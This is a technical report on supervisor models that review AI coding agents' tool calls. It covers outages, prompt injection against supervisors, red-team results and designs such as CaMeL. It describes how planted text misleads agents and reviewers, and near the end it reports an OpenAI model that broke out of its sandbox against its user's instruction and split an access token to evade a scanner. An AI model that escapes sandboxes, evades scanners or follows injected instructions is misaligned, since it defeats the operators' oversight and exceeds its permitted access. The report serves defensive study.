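Claude Code has a fallback for the classifier, but it may not help in the middle of a session. The first auto mode request in a session checks whether Sonnet 5 is available. If it isn't, the classifier uses the session's own model, or an Opus model if the agent runs on one of Anthropic's Fable models. The classifier then keeps the same model for the rest of the session. If Sonnet 5 fails an hour later, starting a new session might restore supervision sooner than waiting. That depends on whether the new session's check also fails,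 which is less certain when Sonnet 5 is only degraded.

OpenAI has had shared outages too. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reported elevated error rates across all three services on 25 July, in the company's fourth incident in four days. The near-perfect uptime that OpenAI reported for the winter therefore does not guarantee similar uptime later.

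### One provider or two

Running the agent and the supervisor with the same provider is usually better for availability. At the Claude API's 99.46% uptime, at least one of them would be down for about 12 hours in 90 days if every outage affected both, and for about 23 hours if their outages were independent. The true figure for one provider is between the two, because some outages affect only one model.

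A second provider reduces availability only slightly if it is very reliable. If the agent's provider is available 99.46% of the time and the supervisor's 99.99%, both are available 99.45% of the time. If the supervisor's provider is also at 99.46%, the total falls to 98.9%. These figures assume that the two fail independently, but they may fail together more often than that if they depend on the same supplier. In October 2025, a disruption affected Claude Code and the Claude API for about two and a half hours. Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* attributes it to an error at an upstream provider, a company whose services Anthropic relies on.

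A shared outage is also safer in one respect, because an agent that stops along with its supervisor can't propose tool calls that the harness might allow unreviewed. If the two use different providers, the supervisor's provider can fail while the agent keeps working, so the harness more often has to either allow calls unreviewed (fail open) or block them (fail closed).

The second provider also receives the transcript, including any private data. In Auto-review, the transcript typically includes relevant tool outputs, which might contain customer records or unpublished code. Reviewing fewer calls means sending the transcript less often, but even one review late in a session can include much of the earlier session. The operator has to trust another company's security and data retention, and protect another access key.

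A second provider is most useful as a backup if the supervisor's model fails while the agent's model keeps working. On 17 August, switching the supervisor to another model from the same provider might have been enough, and would have avoided sending data to a new company. If the agent's whole provider goes down, a backup supervisor elsewhere has nothing to review because the agent has stopped too. An operator who needs work to continue through such an outage must also be able to move the agent to another provider.

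## Prompt injection against the supervisor

A prompt injection can make the supervisor give the harness a wrong verdict. This is harder to notice than an outage, when the harness gets no verdict, because the supervisor seems to be working normally.

The supervisor is vulnerable to prompt injection because a language model receives the policy it applies and the transcript it reviews as one sequence of tokens. The harness can label the two parts, and the provider can train the model to follow instructions only from the policy. But nothing inside the model enforces that separation the way an operating system enforces a sandbox, so untrusted text in the transcript may change the verdict.

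An attacker usually has to deceive both the agent and the supervisor to get a harmful call through. Auto mode's classifier only returns verdicts, so a wrong approval does no harm unless the agent has proposed something harmful. The agent may have done so because the attacker deceived it, or by mistake.

### How hostile text reaches the supervisor

Tool results are the most direct route for prompt injection to reach the supervisor. Web pages, files, command output and replies from outside services can all contain text written by strangers, and an agent may read dozens of them in a session. If the harness copies these results into the transcript, the supervisor reads any hostile text in them, just as the agent does.

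An agent that has accepted a planted instruction may restate it in its own words, so the supervisor reads it in a message from the agent instead of on a suspicious web page. The agent can also mislead the supervisor when there is no attacker. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that justifies a deletion by claiming the target is "definitely agent-owned".

The harness can't remove a call's arguments, because the supervisor has to read the call to judge it. A shell command may include a file name, a comment or a description of a code change, and the agent may have copied any of these from a file it read. Arguments can also disguise what a call does. Under auto mode's instructions, the classifier should therefore judge a call by its real effect, not its wording. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier should judge the program. It should also treat a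 chain of commands as a single action.

Auto mode's classifier reads the same project instruction file, CLAUDE.md, as the agent, so a team can steer both models by writing "never force push" there. But if the file came with a downloaded project, whoever wrote it can also give both models instructions. A company can reduce this risk by reviewing changes to the file as carefully as changes to code.

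Claude Code doesn't accept auto mode rules from settings files inside the project folder. Anthropic's configuration guide explains that a downloaded repository or a build step could otherwise add its own exceptions to the policy. Users have to put these rules in their personal settings, and administrators can put them in the company's managed settings.

When several agents work together, an agent can mistake another agent's message for a user's request. Users can cause similar confusion by pasting an email or an error log into the conversation. The supervisor looks for consent in the user's messages, so it may give the pasted text too much weight. Auto mode and Auto-review can't avoid this by leaving out the user's messages, because both need them to tell what the user wants.

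In auto mode, a user's message overrides an ordinary block rule only if it describes the exact action, so a general request to clean up a repository doesn't authorise a force-push. Under the default policy, no message can override the block on data exfiltration. A pasted sentence that looks like permission should therefore not unblock exfiltration, although a model still has to recognise the call as exfiltration.

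### Wrong approvals and wrong blocks

An attacker who wants a company's data needs the supervisor to approve a harmful call, but one who wants to disrupt the company's work can do so by getting the supervisor to block harmless calls.

Wrong blocks are probably easier to cause. If the supervisor's policy is to block when in doubt, the attacker only has to create doubt, for example by making harmless work look suspicious. Planted text can also set off the API safety filter described in the previous section, so the attacker may not have to persuade the supervisor at all.

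Stopping a run after repeated blocks helps prevent wrong approvals, because a compromised agent could otherwise reword a call until one version got through. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI does this partly to make Codex less likely to game the reviewer. But the limit also lets a saboteur interrupt most runs, since three wrong blocks in a row are enough to stop one.

Explaining a block to the agent involves a similar trade-off. Codex returns the reviewer's written reasons, which help an uncompromised agent find a safer route but may also show a compromised one what to change. Most auto mode sessions return fixed text, which helps both kinds of agent less.

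### What each supervisor reads

Anthropic removes most of the text an attacker could influence before the classifier reads the transcript. OpenAI gives its reviewer more of the session so it can judge an action in context.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups such as file reads and searches | The relevant ones |
| Tool results | No | The relevant ones |
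| Agent's prose | No | Updates that the user can also see |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Extra checks | The harness supplies some facts, such as whether there is unsaved work | The reviewer can run read-only checks, but rarely does |

Anthropic leaves the agent's prose out of the classifier's input so that the agent can't use it to persuade the classifier. It also removes the descriptions that the agent attaches to its tool calls, leaving only the part that will run. It leaves out tool results because most hostile text enters a session through them. The classifier can often block a harmful call without reading the text that prompted it, as in the earlier example of the project's passwords.

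The classifier also judges overeager actions better with the shorter transcript. Anthropic suspects this is because a short transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's own account less chance to influence the verdict.

Auto-review's policy covers actions that follow instructions from untrusted content against the user's wishes. A reviewer can recognise such an action more easily if it can read the content. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address on a client's web page. Auto mode's classifier receives the address but not the page, so it can't determine whether the agent took the address from the client's contact details or from a passage that someone planted for AI agents to find. A reviewer that reads the page may detect the difference, but the planted passage could also mislead it, as it misled the agent.

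The read-only checks involve the same choice on a smaller scale. According to OpenAI, the reviewer is itself a Codex agent and can use these checks to gather missing context. For example, it might look inside a folder before allowing the agent to delete it. The reviewer can't change anything during these checks, which limits the damage if hostile text misleads it. But each file it opens may contain more text that an attacker wrote.

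### What the supervisor can't know without tool results

Withholding tool results hides from the classifier where a value came from. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to cancel a computing job without naming it, and the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123". The agent may have found that name in a list of the user's jobs or may have made it up, and the classifier can't distinguish the two cases. Anthropic accepts this drawback in exchange for resistance to prompt injection.

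The classifier can have even less information when the agent deletes files. In a shell command, a variable such as `$VAR` stands for a value that the shell fills in when the command runs. If the value came from the output of an earlier command, the classifier can't determine what the agent is about to delete. Since version 2.1.205, Claude Code's default policy has therefore blocked recursive forced deletions (which remove a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation) when the target is a variable that the classifier can't resolve.

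The block lifts if the user names the exact path, or if the agent repeats the command with the path written out. The classifier can then check the path against its other deletion rules and may detect, for example, that it leads to a folder outside the project. But the classifier still has no information about how the agent arrived at that path, so it could allow the agent to delete the wrong folder if the path looks like a reasonable target.

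The rule also blocks some safe commands. An agent that creates a temporary folder and stores its random name in a variable may be blocked when it later tries to delete the folder. It then has to try again with the path written out, but this is a minor inconvenience compared with losing an unknown folder.

### Facts from the harness

The harness can give the classifier a fact it lacks without passing on the text that a tool returned. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and reports to the classifier whether the project contains changed or new files, without showing their contents. The check includes new files even if the project's Git settings hide them.

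Repository visibility is harder to establish. A push that would be routine for a private repository can be a leak if the repository is public. In its August post, Anthropic said that the classifier now checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. The configuration guide describes a more limited check, in which the classifier assumes a repository is private unless its host and name suggest otherwise or the transcript shows that it is public.

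If the agent runs a command to check whether the repository is public, the classifier doesn't receive the answer, because it is a tool result. The user can solve this by writing in the conversation that the repository is public. The guide's description covers only requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier, so it doesn't cover what Anthropic's newer server-side check reads.

Operators can fill other gaps with a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs at a set point in a session. After a tool call, a hook can add a note to the result for the classifier to read. In the job example, the hook could look up job abc123 in the company's records and note whether it belongs to the user. The note should contain only facts the hook has checked. If the hook copies raw text from the tool result, it reopens the prompt injection route that Anthropic closed, and the classifier may give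 the text more weight because it appears to come from the application.

These facts help only if the agent can't tamper with them. Auto mode trusts the remote servers the user configured for the project before the session began, but not any the agent adds later. The default policy also blocks the agent from writing to Claude Code's session transcripts or sending keystrokes to its interface.

A hook can also change a call's input after the server-side check has reviewed it. According to Anthropic's error reference, Claude Code then denies the call because the review doesn't cover what would run. The agent can propose the call again so that the server reviews the new version.

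### Scanning text before the agent reads it

Blinding the classifier doesn't protect the agent, which has to read files and web pages to do its work. If hostile text takes control of the agent, the agent can use its tool calls to try to get past the classifier. The probe introduced earlier is meant to reduce the number of attacks that get this far.

The probe's warning is an instruction to distrust the passage and return to the user's request. The agent still receives the full text, so a false alarm does little harm. If an engineer asks the agent to study a known attack, the probe gives an unnecessary warning, but the agent can continue.

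This also limits the probe, which helps only if it recognises the attack and the agent heeds the warning. An attacker can try to write text that the probe does not flag but the agent will follow. Neither of Anthropic's posts gives the probe's miss rate or false alarm rate, so how much it contributes on its own is unknown.

### Checks when agents hand work to each other

Delegation can make an agent's instruction look like a user's. Suppose a main agent reads a hostile web page and then instructs a subagent to change the access settings on a storage account. The instruction appears in the subagent's session where a user's request would normally be. A supervisor that reads only that session would treat the change as a request from someone with authority.

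Anthropic described this check in March, but according to its documentation, the check requires version 2.1.178 or later. Earlier versions reviewed the subagent's actions and finished history, but not its assignment.

The check at the end only adds a warning, because discarding the subagent's results could waste hours of good work if the classifier is wrong. If the main agent relies too much on those results, the classifier can still block the harmful calls that follow.

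Agents can also message each other while they work. Since version 2.1.222, the classifier has reviewed each message sent through Claude Code's messaging tool before Claude Code delivers it. The default rules allow messages between agents in the same session, so most should go through. The review can stop an agent from passing on a dangerous request, but the classifier judges each message without seeing the tool results that may have prompted it.

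### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection in Claude Code and Codex, using the latest public versions as of 17 July 2026. The company wrote 72 scenarios, which it didn't show to Anthropic, and ran each ten times. In each scenario, an attacker placed hostile text where the agent would come across it during a task. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

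| | Attacks that succeeded with no supervisor | Attacks that succeeded with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models, auto mode | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models with auto mode were Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. In the runs without a supervisor, Claude Code had its permission checks switched off, and Codex was in Full Access mode.

The 0% result is weak evidence that auto mode works, because almost no attacks succeeded even with permission checks off. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts. In that case, auto mode prevented about two successes at most, and the probe, which was also absent when permission checks were off, may have contributed. Even if auto mode had no effect, a second run of the test would produce no successes about 13% of the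 time.

Most of the gap between the two products therefore comes from the agents. Claude without a supervisor resisted far more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one. Anthropic says the results mainly measure the underlying models, because the test left out safeguards that each company builds into its own browser tools.

The test gives better evidence that Codex's protections work, since they reduced successful attacks by 69%, from about 137 in 720 to 42. Auto-review can't be credited with the whole reduction, because Full Access also removes the sandbox. Measuring the supervisors alone would require sending both of them the same harmful calls, taken from an agent that had fallen for an attack. Anthropic's synthetic exfiltration set comes closer to such a test, but only for auto mode, which missed 5.7% of it.

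Running each scenario ten times also makes the sample look larger than it is. The ten runs repeat the same attack, so they mostly measure how consistently an agent resists it. With 72 distinct scenarios and no successful attacks, a 95% confidence interval still includes a success rate of about 4% across similar scenarios.

Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models in the results, whereas a determined attacker would keep adjusting an attack to the system being targeted. The models also ran at different reasoning efforts, maximum for GPT-5.6 Sol and high for the Claude models. OpenAI's models did worse on tasks that required using a browser through screenshots than on tasks with text results, so a different mix of tasks would change the 5.83%.

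A 0% result guarantees little, as later work by an outside researcher shows. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time, and that in a few cases auto mode stopped the agent from halting the harmful code.

### OpenAI's own test

Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewer more directly, using synthetic cases in which a prompt injection had led to a harmful request. The reviewer denied 99.3% of requests to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data to an outside service. The rate fell to 90.2% when the team also included destructive deletions and data tampering.

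Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Part of the drop may therefore come from how the team labelled the cases. The post doesn't give the number of cases, so it is hard to judge how precise either rate is. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer.

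The 99.3% is far better than Auto-review's result in the Trajectory Labs test, where 42 of the 137 successful attacks got through. If the reviewer had judged the harmful calls behind all 137 attacks and caught 99.3% of them, only about one would have got through. At 90.2%, about 13 would have.

The reviewer may have missed more attacks in Trajectory Labs' test because they were harder than OpenAI's synthetic cases. Some attacks may also never have reached the reviewer, because Auto-review checks a call to an outside tool only if the tool's labels or the user's settings require approval, and the test used Trajectory Labs' own browser tools. The two tests also took place months apart, with different versions of Codex.

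### Whether two models are safer than one

People often defend a second model with a multiplication. If an attack deceives the agent 10% of the time and the supervisor 10% of the time, it should get past both only 1% of the time. This is correct only if the two failures are independent. The general formula is

*P*(both fail) = *P*(agent fails) × *P*(supervisor fails, given that the agent has failed)

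For example, 10% of attacks might deceive the agent, and the supervisor might also miss 10% of attacks on average. If the supervisor misses half of the attacks that deceive the agent, 5% of all attacks get past both models. If it misses all of them, 10% get past both and the supervisor adds no protection. An operator therefore can't judge how much the supervisor helps from its average miss rate alone.

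Both models can fail on the same attacks simply because some attacks are stronger than others. Suppose 90% of attacks are weak and deceive each model 1% of the time, while 10% are strong and deceive each model 91% of the time. Suppose also that the two models fail independently within each group.

| | Share of attacks | Deceive each model | Deceive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attacks | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
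| Strong attacks | 10% | 91% | 83% |
| All attacks | 100% | 10% | 8.3% |

Each model still fails on 10% of attacks overall, but both fail on 8.3%, more than eight times the 1% expected if their failures were independent. An attacker who tests attacks beforehand and uses only the strong ones will get past both models 83% of the time.

Shared training makes such strong attacks more likely. Anthropic uses a Claude model to supervise Claude agents, and OpenAI uses a Codex agent to supervise Codex. Models trained on similar data by similar methods may be vulnerable to the same wording. A supervisor from another company would probably share fewer of the agent's weaknesses, but it would bring the privacy and availability problems described in the previous section.

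A supervisor can still stop attacks when it uses the same model as the agent. In Joos and Pradel's tests, AgentBouncer stopped most attacks with one model in both roles. Fixed rules stopped some of them, and the model had a narrower question to answer as supervisor than as agent. Because the agent alone failed almost every time, these tests can't show whether the two roles tended to fail on the same attacks.

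The supervisor's independence is also at risk if it reads the same input as the agent, and the two companies handle this differently. When Auto-review's transcript includes the tool result that deceived the agent, the same hostile text can deceive both models. Auto mode's classifier doesn't read that result, so an attacker has to influence the classifier indirectly, through the agent's calls or another channel. This supports Anthropic's claim that the probe and the classifier are much harder to beat together than separately. But although Anthropic describes the classifier's judgment as independent, it hasn't published how often the classifier fails on attacks that have already got past the probe and the agent.

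If everything else stays the same, adding a second model can't increase the number of wrong approvals, because a harmful call has to get past both. But in practice, companies add a supervisor so they can let agents work longer with less human attention. Even if the chance of getting past both models were 1%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

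Checks are less likely to fail together if they use different evidence. Anthropic notes that a classifier judging only actions works well alongside a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. The classifier may block a call even when the agent hides its intentions, and the monitor may find the agent's purpose in its reasoning when its calls look harmless. A fixed rule differs even more from both because it blocks every call that matches its pattern, without any judgment that hostile text could influence.

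## Reviewing only high-risk tool calls

The fee and the delay for one review are about the same whether the agent wants to read a project file or change a production database, but reviewing the database command can prevent far more harm. An operator can weigh the two sides by reviewing a call before execution only if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *c* + *w* × *t* + *f* × *K*

The left side is the average harm the review prevents. It equals the chance that the call is harmful (*p*) times the supervisor's catch rate (*r*, which is 1 minus the miss rate) times the loss if a harmful call runs (*H*). The right side is the cost of the review. It equals the fee (*c*), plus the value of a second of waiting (*w*) times the delay in seconds (*t*), plus the false block rate (*f*) times the cost of a false block (*K*).

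In the table below, the fee comes from the 50-call session with caching, and the catch rate and the 0.4% come from auto mode's March tests. The other numbers are invented.

| | Reading a project file | Changing a production database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss if harmful | $100 | $50,000 |
| Catch rate | 83% | 83% |
| **Harm prevented per review** | **$0.00008** | **$41.50** |
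| Fee | $0.005 | $0.005 |
| One second of waiting | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| False blocks | 0.4% × $1 = $0.004 | 10% × $20 = $2 |
| **Cost per review** | **$0.019** | **$2.015** |

Reviewing the file read costs about 230 times as much as the harm it prevents, while reviewing the database command prevents about 20 times as much harm as it costs.

False blocks account for 99% of the cost of reviewing the database command, so a more accurate supervisor would help much more than a cheaper or faster one. The review would pay for itself even at the poor rates Ji and colleagues measured on ambiguous requests. A supervisor that caught 29.7% of harmful commands and blocked 31.9% of harmless ones would prevent $14.85 of harm at a cost of about $6.40.

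For calls that cost as little to review as the file read, reviewing breaks even when the expected loss (*p* × *H*) is about 2.3 cents. A call that could do $1,000 of damage is then worth reviewing if more than about one in 44,000 such calls is harmful. Many ordinary shell commands probably meet that test.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Chad Kunsman, an engineer who works on cloud systems at Gusto, applies an informal version of this rule. He weighs the time he saves against how catastrophic a mistake could be. He normally uses auto mode but checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure.

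### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes *p* is fixed for each kind of call. That is reasonable for an agent's honest mistakes, but an attacker chooses which kind of call to exploit. If file reads skip review, an attacker who knows this will look for a way to do damage with them, so a long record of harmless reads is weak evidence that later reads will be safe.

To guard against attacks, the operator should work out the worst thing a hijacked agent could do using only unreviewed calls. If it could send customer data to a stranger, the exemption from review is too broad, even if agents have rarely misused it.

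The severity of harms is also hard to quantify. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale where 0 meant something like overwriting a scratch file and 10 meant something like leaking a company's entire source code. An operator can use such a scale to rank harms, but not to work out whether a 10 is twice or a thousand times as bad as a 5.

A rough estimate of what a harmful command would cost is often enough. In the example, the database review is worthwhile if that cost is more than about $2,400, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is $50,000 or $500,000. But the rule uses averages, which don't account for the risk that a single loss would bankrupt the company. A company facing that risk should review the command even if the review costs slightly more than it saves on average.

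### Sorting tool calls by risk

Nobody can estimate *p* and *H* for each call, so an operator can sort calls by whether they can be undone, whether they reach outside the workspace, whether they could expose secrets, and whether they affect other people.

| Tool call | Can someone undo it? | Outside the workspace? | Could it expose secrets? | Other people? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
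| Search the project's files | Nothing to undo | No | Only to the agent | No | Run |
| Edit a source file under version control | Yes | No | No | No | Run |
| Delete a file with no backup | No | No | No | Perhaps | Review |
| Fetch a web page | No | Yes | Yes, in the address | Rarely | Review |
| Send an email | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Review or ask a person |
| Change a production database | Often not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Review or ask a person |

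The risk of a tool call depends on its arguments as well as the tool. A shell command can list the files in a folder or erase the whole disk. If fixed patterns can't classify a command as low-risk or high-risk, the harness should send it for review.

Anthropic's block rules are similar, but they also cover actions that weaken security, such as disabling logging or installing a login key. Turning off a log could pass all four tests because it is local, easy to undo and invisible to colleagues, but it hides whatever the agent does next.

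Other calls look safer than they are. A comment on a code change is usually text for colleagues, but in some projects the comment `atlantis apply` makes an automated system change live infrastructure. The URL of a link to a diagram service can contain a whole private document. Under auto mode's default policy, the classifier should block both unless the user has clearly asked for them.

Companies also differ in how they treat messages to people. Vorwerck reports that Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, engineer Kai Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding but approves actions manually when the agent reviews a colleague's work.

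### What Claude Code and Codex leave unreviewed

Anthropic's March engineering post divides tool calls in Claude Code into three tiers.

| Tier | Tool calls | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | File reads, text searches and other tools that can't change anything, plus calls that the user's own rules allow | Run without the classifier |
| 2 | Edits inside the project folder | Run without the classifier, because the user can inspect them later through version control |
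| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new subagents and file operations outside the project | Go to the classifier |

Claude Code now limits these exemptions. According to Anthropic's documentation, some actions go to the classifier before the agent can take them, even if the user has written a rule that allows them. These include changes to certain protected files, including some of Claude Code's own configuration, and commands that would delete a critical location such as the user's home folder.

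In auto mode, the agent can normally read files even outside the project, which leaves a gap. Claude Code asks the user whether to keep allowing such reads the first time one happens in an interactive session, but not in a session started by a script. The agent could therefore read a private key in the user's home folder without review. Auto mode also leaves file reads out of the transcript, so when the agent later tries to send the key somewhere, the classifier has to recognise the danger from the command alone.

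By default, Codex's sandbox lets the agent read files, edit the folders it has been given and run local commands without network access. According to OpenAI, the supervisor receives a request only when the agent tries to exceed these limits, for example to run a command with extra permissions, reach a blocked network address, edit a file outside those folders or open a new website in the browser.

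The two systems can therefore treat the same command differently. A test suite that needs no network runs unreviewed in Codex, but in Claude Code it goes to the classifier unless a rule allows it. Codex also doesn't have to predict what a shell command will do. If the test suite attempts a hidden upload, the operating system stops it.

### The snapshot of 10,000 actions

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review reviewed only 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex stopped to ask the user three times, compared with the 720 interruptions that manual approval would have required. This is consistent with the estimate by Trębacz and colleagues that Codex stops about 200 times less often with Auto-review.

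Reviewing all 10,000 actions would have required almost 14 times as many reviews. At one second each, the total delay would have been about 2.8 hours instead of 12 minutes. At the 0.9% false block rate estimated earlier, the additional reviews would also have produced about 84 more false blocks, though routine actions inside the sandbox may be easier to judge. AgentBouncer similarly uses rules and stored verdicts to avoid some model calls.

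The snapshot does not show how many of the 9,280 unreviewed actions did harm. OpenAI cautions that the proportions depend on the work and on how the user set up the sandbox.

### Fixing the boundary first

Auto-review approved 99% of the requests, so many of them probably didn't need a model's judgment. OpenAI advises users who get too many routine requests to change the sandbox's boundary before making the reviewer more lenient.

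Suppose a project's build tool writes temporary files to a folder outside the workspace, which causes 200 of the 720 requests. If the user let the agent write to that folder, those requests would disappear and the agent would gain no other access. If the user instead told the reviewer to approve any write outside the workspace that seems related to a build, the reviewer would still have to judge all 200 requests, and a hijacked agent could describe a harmful write as part of a build.

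OpenAI recommends narrow command rules for the same reason. A rule can allow `cargo test`, which runs a Rust program's tests, without allowing every command that begins with `python` or `curl`. Codex keeps records of past reviews on the user's machine, so users can ask Codex which requests come up most often before they change anything.

Even a narrow rule can allow more than it seems to. For example, `cargo test` compiles and runs the project's own test code, which the agent can usually edit without review. If the rule lets that command run outside the sandbox, a hijacked agent could write a harmful test and run it there. The rule is safer if the command stays inside the sandbox.

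### Fixed controls that need no second model

Deny rules are the simplest fixed control. Claude Code enforces them in every mode, even when the user has switched off permission prompts. Engineers at Nuro use them to block recursive deletes, so those commands never reach the classifier.

Allow rules can replace the supervisor entirely for predictable jobs. In Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, the agent can run only read-only commands and calls that the operator has approved in advance. That may be enough for a scheduled job that runs one test suite, but the agent can't use other commands to deal with an unexpected problem. In Joos and Pradel's tests, the agent failed most of its tasks when AgentBouncer had only its fixed rules. Maintaining the rules also takes work. According to Vorwerck, Garner Health's staff compiled lists of approved commands by hand before the company adopted auto mode, but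 combinations of those commands were still rejected.

A sandbox is more flexible because it limits what a command can reach without listing the commands. Anthropic's engineers call it safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network weakens the isolation.

A sandbox can also have weaknesses that let an agent act outside it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the submission publicly.

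Limited credentials restrict the agent even if it gets out of the sandbox. If its database account is read-only, a command to delete records fails. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends credentials that cover only the current job and expire soon, and strict limits on outgoing traffic. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch, but the attempt would have failed without any review if the agent's own account had been unable to grant such roles.

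### CaMeL and other designs that track untrusted data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts how untrusted text can influence the agent. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, it splits the agent's work between two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a plan, and the other reads untrusted text but can't use tools. A program called the interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the operator's policies before every tool call.

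Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be emailed to a colleague, Bob. The planning model writes a short program that fetches the notes, has the other model summarise them and emails the summary to Bob. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes to also email a stranger, the summary may be wrong, but the program will not send a second email. If the program had to take Bob's address from the notes, however, an attacker could substitute a different one. A policy that blocks sending private data to addresses from untrusted sources can prevent this.

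This protection requires the planning model to write the program before any tool has returned a result. That suits summarizing an email better than fixing a bug, where the agent has to read the error message before it can decide what to open next.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using 112 professional tasks that a main agent divides among four specialised agents. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers measured these losses after adding descriptions of what each tool returns, which the planning model needed to write workable programs.

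On a separate benchmark with planted instructions, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from older models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable, because the benchmark used fixed attacks and a real attacker would adapt them to the model.

The attacks that still succeeded exploited handovers between agents. In one demonstration, a main agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants and passed a summary to a messaging agent. The database contained a planted instruction. Each agent ran CaMeL, but the messaging agent received the summary as part of its user's request, followed the instruction and emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately.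 No attack succeeded against this version, called multi-CaMeL, but task completion fell by another 3.2 points on average.

All these runs used CaMeL without data policies. Adding them can reduce its usefulness much further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked every attack with policies on, but its usefulness collapsed. With policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent running on the model MiMo-v2.5.

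Several newer designs aim to recover the lost usefulness:

- ELBA, described in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), lets a model that has read untrusted text keep using tools, within limits. On one set of AgentDojo tasks, it completed about twice as many as CaMeL with policies on and about 15% more with them off. Both systems resisted all 105 attacks even without policies, so the test can't show which is more secure.
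- TACIT checks the agent's program before it runs. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), this allows the agent to use a full programming language, whereas CaMeL accepts only a restricted form of Python.
- *Sightline* (2026) deals with labels that spread too far. A system may mark a result as untrusted because of an input that had no effect on it, and then block a harmless call. Sightline estimates which inputs mattered and drops the other labels. None of 34 attack calls got through, but that is too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent.
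- RANDORI, the design proposed in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reportedly achieved near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness, in tests by its own developers.

Related systems apply the idea more selectively. For example, Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced a call's sensitive arguments, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026).

Tracking where data comes from can't settle every case. If a user tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, an attacker who can edit the file can direct the agent with the user's permission. These designs also don't stop an agent from doing more than the user asked. If the planning model itself decides to delete old branches, no untrusted text influenced the decision, so a supervisor or a person still has to judge whether the user wanted them deleted.

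### The case for reviewing everything

Reviewing only high-risk calls depends on someone identifying them in advance, but an agent can do harm through a series of calls that each look acceptable. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of an agent that installs a package, looks up a credential and then sends a request to an outside server. Each step could be part of ordinary work.

OpenAI observed a deliberate version of this in the model that had escaped its sandbox. While working on another problem, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so there was no whole token for the scanner to detect. It wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was doing this to get around the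 scanner. A check limited to commands that contain a token would have missed this, but a supervisor that read the whole session could have found the plan in the model's own words.

Risk labels can also be wrong. An edit to a project file may configure an automated system that later runs with access to the company's secrets, even though the edit seems easy to undo. Claude Code's classifier can catch such a change when the agent commits or pushes it, but not when the agent first writes it. In Ji and colleagues' tests, more than a third of the actions that changed something were edits that never reached the classifier. Whether Codex reviews a call to an outside tool can depend on labels written by the tool's developer, who may have misjudged the risk or have a reason to hide it.

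Anthropic's documentation lists seven releases of Claude Code that added actions to the default block list, such as changing DNS records and contacting neighbouring containers on the same machine. These additions suggest that earlier lists missed some risks. A fixed list of calls to review is likely to have similar gaps, and the second model, imperfect as it is, would not check any call left off the list.

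Users also remove protections. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, though Anthropic's engineers admit that their list of these rules will always be incomplete.

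OpenAI has found similar rules among its own staff. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent with its safeguards switched off. The supervisor would then be unable to block anything the second agent did.

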